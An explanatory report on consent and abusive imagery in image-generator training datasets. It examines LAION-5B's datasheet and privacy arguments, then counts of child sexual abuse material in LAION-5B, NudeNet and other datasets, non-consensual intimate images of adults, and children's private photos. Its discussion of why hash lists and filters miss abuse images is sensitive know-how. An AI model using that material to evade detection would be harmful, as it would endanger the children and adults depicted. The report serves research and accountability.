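# Verifying the consent of people depicted in the training data of image-generating AI

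## What would it mean to consent to being in training data?

Image generators, such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen, are AI models that produce new pictures from written descriptions. Developers train them on image-text datasets, which are collections of pictures with captions. The largest openly published datasets hold billions of image-caption pairs from the web, and many of the pictures show people. Consent verification means checking for evidence that a depicted person agreed to a stated use, instead of presuming agreement because the picture is public. A depicted person is someone visible in a picture, as distinct from whoever took, owns or uploaded it.

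LAION-5B, a dataset that helped train all three of those generators, went offline in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material (CSAM) among its links. Such material is the worst thing a dataset can contain, but it is also the easiest case in which to judge consent. For most of the other pictures, nobody knows what the people in them agreed to. Defining what they would have to agree to also takes care, because many people handle a picture before a model learns from it.

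### From a web page to a trained model

Suppose a member of a running club photographs six others at its annual dinner, and the club's secretary puts the picture on the club's website with alternative text, the description that screen-reading software speaks aloud for blind visitors. This involves four parties: the depicted people, the photographer (who normally owns the copyright), the uploader, and whoever runs the website. One person may fill several of these roles, but often does not, and a depicted person may not know that the picture is online. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these roles in its audit of CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion image-text pairs released in 2023.

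The next party is an archiver. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, copies web pages in bulk and publishes the copies. A dataset curator then searches the archive for images with alternative text, which becomes the caption. LAION, a German non-profit, built LAION-5B this way. It used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches a picture, and kept English pairs that scored above 0.28 and other pairs that scored at least 0.26. The club dinner photo would be included if its caption scored high enough. In *Models All The Way Down*, Buschek and Thorp calculated that raising the threshold by 0.01 would have removed about 937 million pairs, and that a person looking at each picture for one second, as a full-time job, would need 781 years. LAION removed some images on safety grounds and attached automatic warnings to others, but no step of the process involved finding out who was in a picture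 or what they had agreed to.

The curator publishes a table in which each row holds a link to an image file, the caption and some measurements. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Do Data Owners Say No?* that the curator downloads the pictures for its own tests and then releases only the links. A distributor, usually the company Hugging Face, hosts the table. Each developer who wants the pictures has to download them again from the original servers, which LAION estimated ten machines could do in a week. The developer filters the pictures, trains a model on them and perhaps releases the model, after which people who have never heard of the running club can use it to make pictures.

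The table gives the address of the image file but not the page where the picture appeared. A hosting or delivery company often stores the file. In the part of CommonPool that Lee and colleagues examined, such companies accounted for nearly half of the samples from the fifty largest sources. Anyone trying to trace consent would therefore start from a file without an accompanying article, an uploader's name or terms of use.

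A developer may download the pictures years after the crawl, by which time the website's owner may have changed their mind. Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to list the automated programs they want to keep out. Hong and colleagues found that the tool that downloads CommonPool respects refusals attached to a single image but ignores robots.txt. In a subset containing a small fraction of one per cent of the dataset, Lee and colleagues counted about 314,000 samples from sites that now bar Common Crawl's crawler completely. The links stayed in the dataset, though the researchers suspect that these sites changed their rules after the crawl.

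### Four permissions

Someone could ask each person at the club's table for four separate permissions: to photograph them, to publish the picture, to let a stranger collect it for a dataset, and to let a developer use it to train a system that can generate new pictures of people.

All six people said yes to the first question when they looked up and smiled. Perhaps five were happy to appear on the club's website and the sixth, who had told her employer she was ill, was not. The secretary may not have asked any of them. Nobody asked them the third and fourth questions. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), a paper on collective forms of consent, raises the same difficulty for social media, where users post pictures of people who have no account and so never accepted any terms. Bird, Ungless and Kasirzadeh (2023), in *Typology of Risks of Generative Text-to-Image Models*, observe that public debate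 about training data has centred on copyright, and draw attention instead to the people in the images, including cases where their wishes conflict. The six people in a group photo may disagree about how it can be used, and there is no obvious rule for combining their answers.

Someone who sends an intimate picture to a partner agreed to the picture being taken, and may have taken it herself, but she agreed to only one person seeing it. If the partner later posts it publicly, a crawler will find it like any other public image. A curator who treats public availability as a sign of consent will then take the partner's betrayal as evidence that she agreed.

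American law now separates consent to the creation of an intimate picture from consent to its publication. The U.S. Senate's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), as introduced, defines consent as "an affirmative, conscious, and voluntary authorization" given without force, fraud or coercion. A person who agreed to the picture's creation, or showed it to someone else, has not thereby agreed to its publication. The President signed the Act in May 2025. The Act doesn't cover collection or training, but its reasoning can easily be extended to them, since consent to one step is weak evidence of consent to the next.

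The fourth permission also differs in kind from the others. A person who agrees to publication can roughly picture the result, but Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) argue in *Can AI be Consentful?* that no one can do this for a generative model. Valid consent must be informed, voluntary and given by someone able to decide, and they hold that consent to training can't be informed because the possible outputs are endless. Their example is a voice actor who records for audiobooks and whose voice the same model could then use for hate speech or financial advice. They add that withdrawing consent means little once a model has learned from the data.

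This seems to me too strong if it means that nobody could ever consent to training. People who sign a release for stock photographs, a form permitting stated uses of their picture, cannot foresee every advertisement either, and we usually accept their signature as covering a described range of uses. But the argument does establish that the range has to be described. A signer can learn very little from the phrase "AI training" alone about whether the model will be able to reproduce her face.

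Even when people give informed consent to be photographed for a dataset, their pictures can later be used in ways that consent did not clearly cover. JAFFE, a small dataset made in 1996 for research on perception, contains photographs of Japanese women posing facial expressions. The volunteers gave informed consent, and the terms allow only non-commercial scientific use. *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (Lyons, 2020) reports that two art exhibitions, in Milan and Paris, displayed the pictures without asking the women. Visitors and press photographers then spread them across social media, and a picture agency offered for sale an image showing one woman's face. Lyons says she was shocked. He co-created JAFFE and is an aggrieved party, but his account of the terms is specific. He also reports, without complaint, that computer scientists had long used JAFFE to train and test classifiers, which its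 makers had not intended. Whether the volunteers agreed to that depends on how broadly one reads "scientific research".

### Three kinds of imagery

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) depicts children, who cannot consent to the abuse or to a record of it, so there is no consent to verify. Similarly, the TAKE IT DOWN Act's offences concerning pictures of adults include elements about consent, while those concerning minors do not (Congressional Research Service, *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2025).

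Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual or nude pictures of a person made or shared without that person's agreement. The person could have consented, but refused or was never asked. The rest are ordinary pictures, from club dinners to press photographs, and whether the people in them consented is unknown. Lyons makes this point by contrasting researchers who photograph volunteers, and know exactly what consent they hold, with researchers who scrape the web, and generally do not.

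NCII cannot be distinguished from ordinary pictures by appearance. A nude photograph that an adult performer sold to a website can look the same as one that a former partner leaked, and software that recognises nudity will flag both. The performer's contract also leaves the fourth question open, since she agreed to appear on a website for pay, not to have her pictures used to train a generator that may compete with her or imitate her. Bird and colleagues note that discussions of explicit material in datasets tend to focus on the people exposed to it and overlook the sex workers who appear in it.

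Proving that consent is absent therefore differs from proving that it exists. A single fact can establish absence: the person is a child, the file matches one that a hotline (a body authorised to receive and assess reports of CSAM) has already confirmed, or the depicted person objects. In two US legal procedures, for example, the depicted person gives evidence about one picture. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, she can request the removal of an intimate picture by sending the platform a signed notice stating a good-faith belief that it was published without consent, and the platform has 48 hours to act. The plaintiff must prove more in the federal civil action available since October 2022. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Civil Action for Disclosure of Intimate Images*, she must show that the defendant knew she had not consented or recklessly disregarded that possibility.

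To prove consent, a checker would need to identify everyone in the picture, find an authorisation from each of them, and confirm that each was an adult and free to refuse, that the wording covers training, and that nobody has since withdrawn. If any of this can't be established, the picture's status is unknown. Verifying consent would mean dropping every picture that lacks a required document, whereas a search for abuse images keeps every picture that isn't flagged. A curator could therefore remove every known abuse image from a dataset and still not know whether anyone in the remaining pictures had agreed to be there.

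### How LAION answered the questions

The paper announcing *LAION-5B* includes a datasheet, a standard questionnaire in which a dataset's makers describe its origins and limits. When asked whether the people concerned had been notified, LAION answered, "Individuals were not notified about the data collection."

In its datasheet, LAION wrote that it follows Common Crawl's practice of obeying robots.txt, and "thus users consent to their sites being crawled". Here LAION is inferring the consent of whoever runs the website from the lack of an objection. It conceded that the people depicted "might not have given their consent" to the upload, which amounts to saying it doesn't know whether they did. Elsewhere in the datasheet, LAION states its working assumption that whatever it found on the open web "was intended to be shared freely".

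For people who wanted to withdraw their data, LAION offered a search tool for finding links to it. Someone who found a picture could ask the hosting website to delete it, which would break the link, or ask LAION to remove the link. This helps only people who already suspect they are in the dataset, and neither option removes copies that developers have already downloaded. Hong and colleagues report that when one person found their medical records through LAION-5B, a LAION author replied that the hosting website was responsible, since LAION was not hosting the images. The public search tool has since gone offline.

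LAION did publish its dataset and these answers, while OpenAI, for one, did not disclose the data behind CLIP or its image generator DALL-E. LAION also wrote that the raw dataset was for research only and that no one should put models trained on it into production, but companies did so anyway.

### Does publication settle the matter?

The datasheet rests on an argument that many developers would accept. The picture was on a public page where anyone could see it, search engines had already copied it, and the site's owner could have blocked crawlers. No one expects newspaper readers to ask permission from the people in a photograph, so, the argument goes, developers shouldn't have to ask either. The University of Washington's human subjects office reasoned similarly when it told LAION that the project needed no ethics review, because the data were public and the researchers did not intervene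 with the people depicted.

One weakness of the argument is that it treats someone else's decision as the depicted person's own. Pistilli and Trevelin quote Warren and Brandeis, the American lawyers who set out the modern right to privacy in 1890, as holding that this right ends when the individual publishes the facts or consents to their publication. Neither the club secretary nor the former partner is the person depicted.

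The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offers a more general reply in her theory of contextual integrity, which goes back to *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). The theory defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information, rather than as secrecy or control, and what counts as appropriate depends on the norms of the setting in which people shared it. Patients expect their doctor to pass records to another doctor but would be angry if the same doctor sold those records to a marketing firm. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) describes a flow by five things: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the conditions under which it passes. To judge a new practice, one compares all five before and after. She applies the method to court records, which were always public in the courthouse, and shows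 why "public is public" is a poor defence of putting them online.

In the club dinner example, the people and their faces stay the same, but the sender changes from the club to a curator, and the recipients change from visitors who happen upon the page to any developer in the world. The conditions change too. People used to glance at the picture on a page that the club could take down, but now companies copy it in bulk with other pictures and train on it. Hong and colleagues found real pictures with the same history, including one that a high-school student had supplied for a news interview about attending a queer event.

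Contextual integrity is hard to apply when people disagree about the norms of a setting, especially a new one. It can show that a flow of information has changed without showing that the change is wrong. It is also not a theory of consent. Nissenbaum considers it appropriate for tax authorities to collect information about people's earnings without asking permission. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011), she argues that asking people to agree to notices cannot work, because they cannot grasp all the relevant facts when they choose. A defender of web-scale training could therefore accept contextual integrity and still maintain that training on ordinary public pictures is, or should become, an acceptable flow. They would need to argue this from what training does to the people depicted, not from the fact that the page was public. No such argument is available for the picture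 the woman sent to her partner, because she shared it under the norm that nobody else would see it.

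## How much child abuse imagery has been found in training datasets?

CSAM is never consensual, so the question is how much of it the datasets contain. Very few people have tried to count it, partly because of the law. David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, said in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that people may not legally search for such images and must report any they come across.

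Before December 2023, the evidence of child abuse imagery in LAION-5B was anecdotal. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reports that developers had been pointing out some of the images in online forums since April of that year. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* cites public chats showing that LAION's leaders knew as early as 2021 that their crawl might have picked up such material. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, told Bloomberg in 2023 that he was unaware of any in the dataset, but admitted that he had not reviewed it in great depth (The Register, *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset*, 2023). The two accounts are compatible, since nobody had searched the dataset systematically.

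### The count in LAION-5B

Thiel published the first such search, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, on 20 December 2023. He found 3,226 suspected items, of which outside organisations validated 1,008. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a hotline whose staff may lawfully view such images, did most of the checking. The Stanford researchers viewed none of the images. C3P confirmed matches "where possible", according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, so the other 2,218 items could still be abuse imagery.

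Thiel searched more than 32 million entries, about half of one per cent of LAION-5B. He concentrated on entries that LAION's software had marked as probably unsafe, meaning sexually explicit, because abuse images were most likely to be there.

These figures count entries in a table, and several entries can lead to copies of the same picture. At one stage of the search, 88 matches came from only 43 different pictures, some of which appeared up to eight times, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*. The number of children is therefore unknown and may be well below the number of links. Repetition makes things worse for the child pictured, because a model trained on the dataset processes that picture repeatedly.

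The 1,008 links make up 0.000017 per cent of the dataset, or about one in six million, but the law on possession does not depend on that share. Thiel concluded that anyone who had downloaded the full set of pictures in late 2023 was holding thousands of illegal images. He told Hendrix that nobody was quite sure how the law would treat this, since legislators had more intentional collecting in mind.

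### Why the true number is higher

Thiel called his result "a significant undercount". IT World Canada lists his four reasons: incomplete hash lists, dead links, no access to LAION's original copies of the pictures, and the limited accuracy of the software that marks entries as unsafe.

A hash list is a list of digital fingerprints of known abusive files, so it covers only what a hotline has already seen. The number of matches depends heavily on which list is used. LAION (2024) ran its own comparison while preparing a cleaned version of the dataset. The 14 million fingerprints from C3P matched 1,129 links, while the 2.2 million from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British hotline, matched 18. C3P's list was about six times as long but matched about sixty times as many links. If LAION had used only the IWF's list, it could have reported in good faith that the dataset contained almost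 no abuse imagery.

The effect of dead links is easier to estimate. About 30 per cent of the links Thiel checked no longer worked. If the missing pictures contained abuse at the same rate as the surviving ones, the full number would be 1/0.7, or about 1.4, times what he found. Thiel gave a figure of 30 to 50 per cent more. He also expected abuse images to disappear from the web faster than other pictures, which would make the correction larger. He could not examine the missing pictures without LAION's original copies.

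The weakness of the unsafe marking is harder to measure. Most of what Thiel found had high unsafe scores, but he had started from entries with high scores, so his results are weak evidence about the rest of the dataset. He later gave LAION the fingerprints of 92 items with lower scores, so the software missed at least some.

When Hendrix asked how much larger the problem might be, Thiel said his gut feeling was two to five times what he had found. He did not say whether he meant the confirmed links, which would give roughly 2,000 to 5,000, or the suspected ones, which would give roughly 6,500 to 16,000.

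LAION disputes the larger estimates. Its comparison used fingerprints it had computed from the original pictures in early 2023, and combined lists from C3P, the IWF and Thiel. After removing overlaps, it had 2,236 matching links, or 0.000038 per cent of the dataset. LAION calls this a strict upper bound and says it refutes claims that the dataset held many thousands of such links.

Unlike Thiel's search, the comparison covered the whole dataset, including entries nobody had marked as unsafe, and it could match pictures that had since vanished from the web. But LAION used cryptographic hashes, which match only exact copies of a file. A known abuse picture no longer matches once it has been resized or saved again at lower quality, and a picture that no hotline has seen cannot match at all. So 2,236 may be an upper bound on the working links to exact copies of files these organisations had listed,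 but it is not an upper bound on abuse imagery in the whole dataset, where Thiel's search found 3,226 suspected items.

LAION also reasons that about 1,228 of its matches were probably dead links by December 2023, since Thiel had used the same information from C3P and validated only 1,008 live links. Some of them may instead have been among the entries Thiel never examined. Whether a link was dead by then matters less than LAION implies. A dead link can no longer lead anyone to the picture, but developers trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion in 2022, when more of the links still worked. An estimate of what those models learned from should therefore include the dead links. The total for a particular model may still differ from the total for the dataset. Stability AI, which funded Stable Diffusion's development, told The Register that it had trained on a filtered subset, but declined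 to clarify whether that subset contained abuse images.

### A nudity detector's training data

The second dataset with a detailed count, NudeNet, is much smaller. It contains more than 700,000 pictures from social media, image hosts and pornography sites, and was used to train software that recognises nudity. Website operators can use such software to keep explicit pictures away from users, and dataset curators can use it to keep such pictures out of training data.

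In October 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) published *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, its analysis of the collection. Using image matching and manual review, C3P staff found nearly 680 images that they knew or suspected to be child sexual abuse and exploitation material or other harmful and abusive material of minors. More than 120 showed identified or known victims. The total includes harmful material that is not CSAM in the strict sense, and it is incomplete because C3P did not search for abuse material that was new to it.

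That is nearly one picture in a thousand, a far higher rate than in LAION-5B, as one would expect of a collection assembled to contain nudity and drawn partly from pornography sites. Collectors often have only the uploader's claim that the people shown are adults.

The dataset had been available for download since June 2019. C3P found more than 250 academic works that cited it, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. A classifier is a model that scores how likely a picture is to belong to a category. In a sample of 50 of these projects, 13 had used the pictures and 29 had used the classifier. The 13 teams may have been storing abuse images on university computers without knowing it. The 29 teams didn't need to hold any pictures, but the classifier they used had been trained to recognise nudity partly on images of children being abused.

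404 Media's *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images* covers the same findings. Mark Russo, a mobile app developer, put the dataset in his Google Drive, and Google suspended his accounts for holding abuse material. He reported the dataset to a child-safety organisation, which eventually led to its removal, but he could not get into his accounts for months (404 Media's later article, *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data*). His experience gives other developers reason to be nervous about checking datasets for such material or reporting what they find.

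### What companies report about their own data

Anyone could download LAION-5B and NudeNet, so outsiders could examine them. The only broad figure for AI companies' private datasets comes from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American hotline. In 2025, it received more than 12,000 reports of CSAM that companies said they had identified in training data, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*.

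The figure of 12,000 reports excludes 1.1 million from Amazon, which NCMEC counts separately because they contained no information that investigators could act on. But according to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Amazon says its reports flagged known abuse images in training data, so the 12,000 understates what companies found. Excluding Amazon's reports also explains why NCMEC has published two totals for AI-related reports in 2025, 1.5 million and more than 400,000. The 12,000 figure is the same in both.

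One report can include several images, so the number of reports doesn't show how many images were found. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) puts the year's reports of all kinds at 21.3 million, with 61.8 million files attached, or about three per report. That average may not hold for reports about training data, which might each cover a single file or a whole batch. NCMEC does not say which datasets those reports concerned or how large the datasets were. More than 133,000 other reports had some connection with generative AI but too little detail to classify.

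The number also depends on how thoroughly companies scan their data, and a company that never scans will file no reports. A rise from one year to the next could therefore mean that the data contains more abuse images or that companies are checking more carefully. The figure does show that companies were still finding abuse images in training data two years after Thiel's search, in quantities that make it hard to treat LAION-5B as an isolated case.

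### Why the counts cannot be added or ranked

Two research teams have also published figures while building new datasets. *From Pixels to Prose* (Singla, Yue and colleagues, 2024) describes PixelProse, a set of more than 16 million pictures with new, detailed captions. About 6.2 million of the pictures came from CommonPool, the dataset of 12.8 billion image-text pairs. The team checked these with PhotoDNA, Microsoft's tool for recognising known abuse images even after slight alteration, and removed all 92 matches.

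Singla and colleagues think the 92 matches were probably false alarms, because Google's Gemini model, which wrote the captions and has its own child-safety filter, had not flagged them. This is weak evidence, because Gemini's filter and PhotoDNA do different jobs, and a general filter can miss a picture that is on a hotline's list. Thiel told Hendrix that false matches in PhotoDNA do occur but are unlikely, and he had C3P check his matches. Singla and colleagues report no such check, so anywhere from none to all of the 92 could be abuse images.

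In *mOSCAR*, Futeral, Zebaze and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of 1.15 billion images covering 163 languages. They screened it with a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, which can flag images that are not on any hash list. They set it to flag too much so that it would miss little, and discarded the entire web page whenever it flagged an image. This removed 0.07 per cent of the images. They do not report confirming that any of these images showed abuse.

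| Dataset and source | Size | Part searched | Count and unit | Confirmed by | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-5B (Thiel) | 5.8 billion links | Over 32 million entries, chiefly those marked unsafe | 3,226 suspected links, 1,008 of them validated | Outside organisations, chiefly C3P (the 1,008 only) | 0.000017% of all links (validated) |
| LAION-5B (LAION) | 5.8 billion links | All entries, for exact copies of listed files | 2,236 links | No new check; relies on the lists | 0.000038% |
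| NudeNet (Canadian Centre for Child Protection) | Over 700,000 images | The collection, for material known to C3P | Nearly 680 images, known or suspected | C3P's own staff | About 0.1% |
| PixelProse, CommonPool part (Singla and colleagues) | 6.2 million images | All of this part | 92 matching images | Nobody | 0.0015% |
| mOSCAR (Futeral and colleagues) | 1.15 billion images after filtering | Images downloaded for the dataset | Images removed, number not given | Nobody | 0.07% removed |
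| Companies' training data, 2025, without Amazon (NCMEC) | Unknown | Unknown | Over 12,000 reports | The companies' own statements | Cannot be calculated |

Adding up the counts would mix links, images and reports and count some pictures more than once. The first two rows describe the same dataset, and all 1,008 of Thiel's validated links are among LAION's 2,236. CommonPool and LAION-5B both come from Common Crawl's archive, and Hong and colleagues note that CommonPool's makers say the two overlap substantially. Companies that reported to NCMEC may have been scanning copies of either dataset.

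The rates are also misleading, because they depend on how each dataset was searched, and a curator who ran no search would have a rate of zero. The rate for mOSCAR is about 4,000 times that for LAION-5B, but Futeral and colleagues searched broadly and discarded everything they flagged, while the LAION-5B figure includes only what an outside organisation had validated.

Even within one row, the rate depends on the denominator. Dividing Thiel's 1,008 links by the 32 million entries he examined, instead of the 5.8 billion in the dataset, gives about 0.003 per cent, which is 180 times higher. The lower rate treats every entry he did not examine as clean, and the higher one covers only entries he chose because they looked suspicious, so neither estimates how common abuse images were in LAION-5B. To estimate that, or to rank datasets, someone would have to draw random samples from each dataset,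 run the same detectors on them and have a hotline check what was flagged. Even this would be hard because the material is so rare. At one link in six million, a random sample of a million entries would most likely contain none.

### Data that nobody has publicly searched

CommonPool is the largest open dataset discussed here, more than twice the size of LAION-5B, and no one has published a search of the whole dataset for child abuse imagery. *DataComp* (2023), the paper that introduced it, lists four steps in building it: collecting and downloading the data, filtering out explicit content, removing images that would give away the answers to later tests, and blurring faces. The filter for explicit content removed about 19 per cent of the image-text pairs. The listed steps do not include checking the images against a list of known abuse images.

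Singla and colleagues checked 6.2 million pictures, about one in 2,000 of CommonPool's pairs. Scaling up their 92 matches would give about 190,000 for the whole dataset, but this number is worthless as an estimate because the matches may be false and the team selected pictures with English captions that fitted them well. CommonPool's overlap with LAION-5B is a better reason for concern, since pictures that Thiel found in LAION-5B may well be in CommonPool too.

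Even less is known about the data behind most commercial image generators. Developers have become cautious about disclosing their training data, according to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), so it is hard to tell how much current models depend on LAION's datasets. Thiel suspected that other generative models had the same problem to varying degrees. He also expected people to read his findings as an indictment of open models, although LAION's openness about its data had made his investigation possible.

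When training data is closed, outsiders have only allegations and companies' own reports to go on. Tech Times UK's *Grok Allegedly Trained on Child Abuse Images* (September 2026) covers a lawsuit that accuses xAI of training its chatbot Grok on child abuse images. No court has ruled on the claim, and nobody outside xAI can test it without access to the training data.

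## What is known about intimate images of adults and private photographs?

Nobody appears to have published a count of adult NCII in any major image-text dataset. Researchers can count CSAM because hotline staff have looked at millions of pictures and recorded fingerprints of the illegal ones. No hotline has a full list of adult NCII, and existing block lists contain only reported pictures.

The facts that make an adult picture abusive often lie outside the frame, so looking at the pictures would not fill the gap. In 2015 a woman's ex-boyfriend uploaded an intimate video of her, without her knowledge, to several websites belonging to MindGeek (now Aylo), the company behind Pornhub. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Investigation into Aylo (formerly MindGeek)'s Compliance with PIPEDA* (2024), the company did not ask for her consent because its normal practice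 was to rely on uploaders to declare that everyone shown had agreed. The Office ruled that this was not a reasonable effort to find out whether they had.

An auditor who came across a still from that video could only have learned that it was abusive by identifying the woman, finding her and asking her, which is itself intrusive.

Thiel did not count adult NCII in his search of LAION-5B, but he called its presence in web-scale datasets "essentially certain", as quoted by Courthouse News. He left such pictures out of his "thousands of illegal images" because their legality varies more, according to remarks quoted by 404 Media. A survey of American internet users supports his claim that these datasets contain NCII. Data & Society's *Nonconsensual Image Sharing* found that 2 per cent of them had had someone post a nude or nearly nude picture of them without permission. That figure doesn't show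 how many pictures were posted or how many reached pages open to a crawler.

An auditor would have to check a very large number of links. When LAION produced a version of its dataset without most of the sexually explicit material, it removed about 176 million links, or 3 per cent of the total. If one in ten thousand of those led to NCII, LAION-5B held about 17,600 such links, roughly eight times the number of CSAM matches LAION reported, and if one in a hundred did, it held about 1.8 million. Both shares are hypothetical, and no published evidence favours either.

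### What auditors found by looking

The nearest thing to a count comes from ImageNet, an older dataset that sorts pictures into labelled categories instead of pairing them with captions. In *Large Datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) examined its most widely used part, about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories. Face-analysis software found people in more than 83,000 of them. The researchers then used a nudity-scoring model to pick out five categories, all types of clothing, and searched those by hand. They found about sixty pictures that were pornographic, showed exposed genitals, or came from voyeurs who had photographed women on beaches or up their skirts.

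They could easily identify many of the women with a commercial reverse image search, including teachers, medical professionals and professors. They alerted the curators and decided not to publish further details about the pictures because they feared people would search for the images.

Sixty is a minimum, because 995 categories were not searched by hand. Some of the sixty may also not be NCII, since some of the people in the pornographic pictures may have agreed to publication. The voyeuristic pictures are the clearest cases because the position of the camera shows that the woman did not pose. A picture that she took for a partner, and that he later posted, has no such sign. A search by eye will therefore tend to miss NCII that doesn't visibly show a lack of consent.

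Prabhu and Birhane also list the number of "consensual images" in six large datasets, including ImageNet, as zero. The zero is best read as meaning that the curators had collected no consent, since Prabhu and Birhane had not asked the people depicted, many of whom might not have minded. In another of the six, 80 Million Tiny Images, they reported racist and otherwise offensive labels, and its curators withdrew it after press coverage. It is sometimes cited alongside ImageNet as if the audit had found the same things in both.

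In Open Images, another of the six, the researchers found photographs of children from the photo-sharing site Flickr and confirmed with the uploader, through the Flickr page, that consent was missing. The dataset's makers had relied on Creative Commons licences, which photographers use to let others reuse their work. Such a licence covers copyright but doesn't show whether the child or a parent agreed to anything. The researchers could check because they had a link to a page where they could contact the uploader, whereas a row in LAION-5B gives only the address of an image file.

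A year later, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) examined LAION-400M in *Multimodal datasets*. This predecessor of LAION-5B has about 414 million image-text pairs from web pages crawled between 2014 and 2021. The researchers typed everyday words connected with women into its public search tool and got back a great deal of pornography, including rape scenes and doctored pictures of female celebrities. A rape scene may come from a staged film or record a real assault, and a viewer often cannot tell which.

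The search tool might have favoured such pictures, so the team also checked the dataset's captions directly. They pulled out every entry whose caption contained one of three everyday words. Depending on the word, 16 to 34 per cent of those entries also had a sexual term in the caption or link. LAION's automatic warning had classed about 60 per cent of the entries with a sexual term as unlikely to be explicit, and only 5 per cent as explicit.

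Birhane and colleagues took this as a sign that the warning was unreliable. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because one of the seven terms on their list has innocent uses and its letters also occur inside the word "photo". If their program matched letters instead of whole words, it would have included many harmless pictures, and the warning would have been correct for those. The searches do show that pornography was easy to find in LAION-400M, but not how much of it was NCII.

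### Where researchers get nude pictures

People who build software to recognise nudity need nude pictures to train and test it, so they have more reason than most to ask where such pictures come from. In *Stop the Nonconsensual Use of Nude Images in Research* (2025), Cintaqia, Arya and colleagues reviewed 153 computer-science papers that used real nude images and found none that discussed whether the people shown had consented.

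Almost two-thirds of the papers created new datasets, and a fifth of those did not mention a source. Others used search engines, social networks and forums where people often post non-consensual intimate images. Some researchers collected abusive material deliberately, and the collectors of one set of pictures said it came from "hidden or self cameras". A few used search criteria loose enough to bring in pictures of minors.

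The researchers then spread the pictures further. More than half of the papers included nude images as examples, sometimes with the faces uncovered, and five teams put their datasets online. About a quarter of the papers said that people needed to label the pictures by hand, but they gave little information about who the labellers were and did not explain how they were kept from passing the pictures on. A woman who had persuaded a website to delete her picture could therefore still find it in a scientific conference's archive, where removal requests are rare and copies remain available for a long time.

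Most of this work was for training detectors, not image generators, so the review doesn't measure what generators were trained on. It does show that researchers asked little about consent, even when nudity was the subject of their research. Cintaqia and colleagues found virtually no difference between how researchers handled nude images and how they handled any other dataset.

Careful researchers also struggle to find pictures with documented consent. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) presents a test for whether someone has adapted an image generator to produce CSAM, without making it produce any. To develop the test, the researchers collected adult sexual content from the internet and removed whatever Thorn's detection software flagged as possible CSAM. No software could have identified which of the remaining adults had consented. The researchers promised to delete the collection when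 the paper was published, and they call research into consensually collected adult datasets essential. Cintaqia and colleagues similarly propose a data trust of nude and sexual images, in which contributors give continuing consent and participants help govern how researchers use the images.

### Pornography from unknown uploaders

Pornhub's removal of unverified videos in December 2020 gives an indirect idea of how much online pornography was uploaded by unidentified people. Until then, anyone could upload to the site. After a *New York Times* column about CSAM and other non-consensual videos there, Visa and Mastercard announced that they would stop processing its payments. Pornhub then suspended every video that had not come from a content partner or a member of its performer programme. BuzzFeed News reported that the number of searchable videos fell from 13.5 million on a Sunday night to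 2.9 million by Monday afternoon, which means that nearly four-fifths of the videos had no verified uploader.

The web crawls behind CommonPool run from 2014 to 2022, mostly before the removal. If other sites that accepted uploads were like Pornhub, much of the pornography the crawlers could reach was uploaded by unidentified people. This inference is based on one website, which hosted videos, whereas the datasets contain still pictures. It also assumes that the crawlers collected from such sites in rough proportion to what was there.

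Videos from unverified uploaders did not necessarily show unwilling people. Users had also uploaded pirated professional pornography, feature films, video-game footage and a bootleg recording of the musical *Hamilton* to Pornhub. Verified uploaders, meanwhile, could post videos made without valid consent. The company Girls Do Porn remained a content partner while 22 women were suing it for fraud, and prosecutors later charged it with sex trafficking. Its videos would have counted as verified. The removal therefore shows how much of the site's pornography had no accountable person attached to it, not how much was NCII.

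### Children's private photographs

People may object to the use of pictures of them that are not sexual. The campaign group Human Rights Watch (2024) reported finding 170 photographs of Brazilian children in LAION-5B. They show births, birthday parties, children dancing in their underwear at home and students giving presentations at school. One shows a two-year-old touching her newborn sister's fingers. Its caption and the data stored in the file give both girls' names and the hospital where the baby was born.

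A month later, Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) added 190 photographs from Australia. One is a still of two boys pulling faces, from a YouTube video that its maker had set to "unlisted", which kept it out of the site's search results. Families, schools and hired photographers had posted other pictures, some a decade before LAION-5B existed, and many do not seem to turn up in an ordinary online search.

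The group reviewed less than 0.0001 per cent of the dataset, or fewer than 5,850 entries, so the 360 photographs it found would make up at least 6 per cent of what it examined. That rate cannot be applied to the other 5.85 billion entries, because the group was presumably searching for children from particular countries rather than sampling at random. But finding so many photographs in so small a part of the dataset supports the group's view that the true number is much higher.

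LAION confirmed to Human Rights Watch that the photographs were in the dataset and promised to remove them. It also argued that children and their guardians should take such pictures off the internet because that was the most effective protection against misuse. LAION was more guarded in a later account, writing that Human Rights Watch had reported 399 links that might contain private information about children, and that none were illegal. It wrote that only some turned out to contain such information, but it removed every match anyway.

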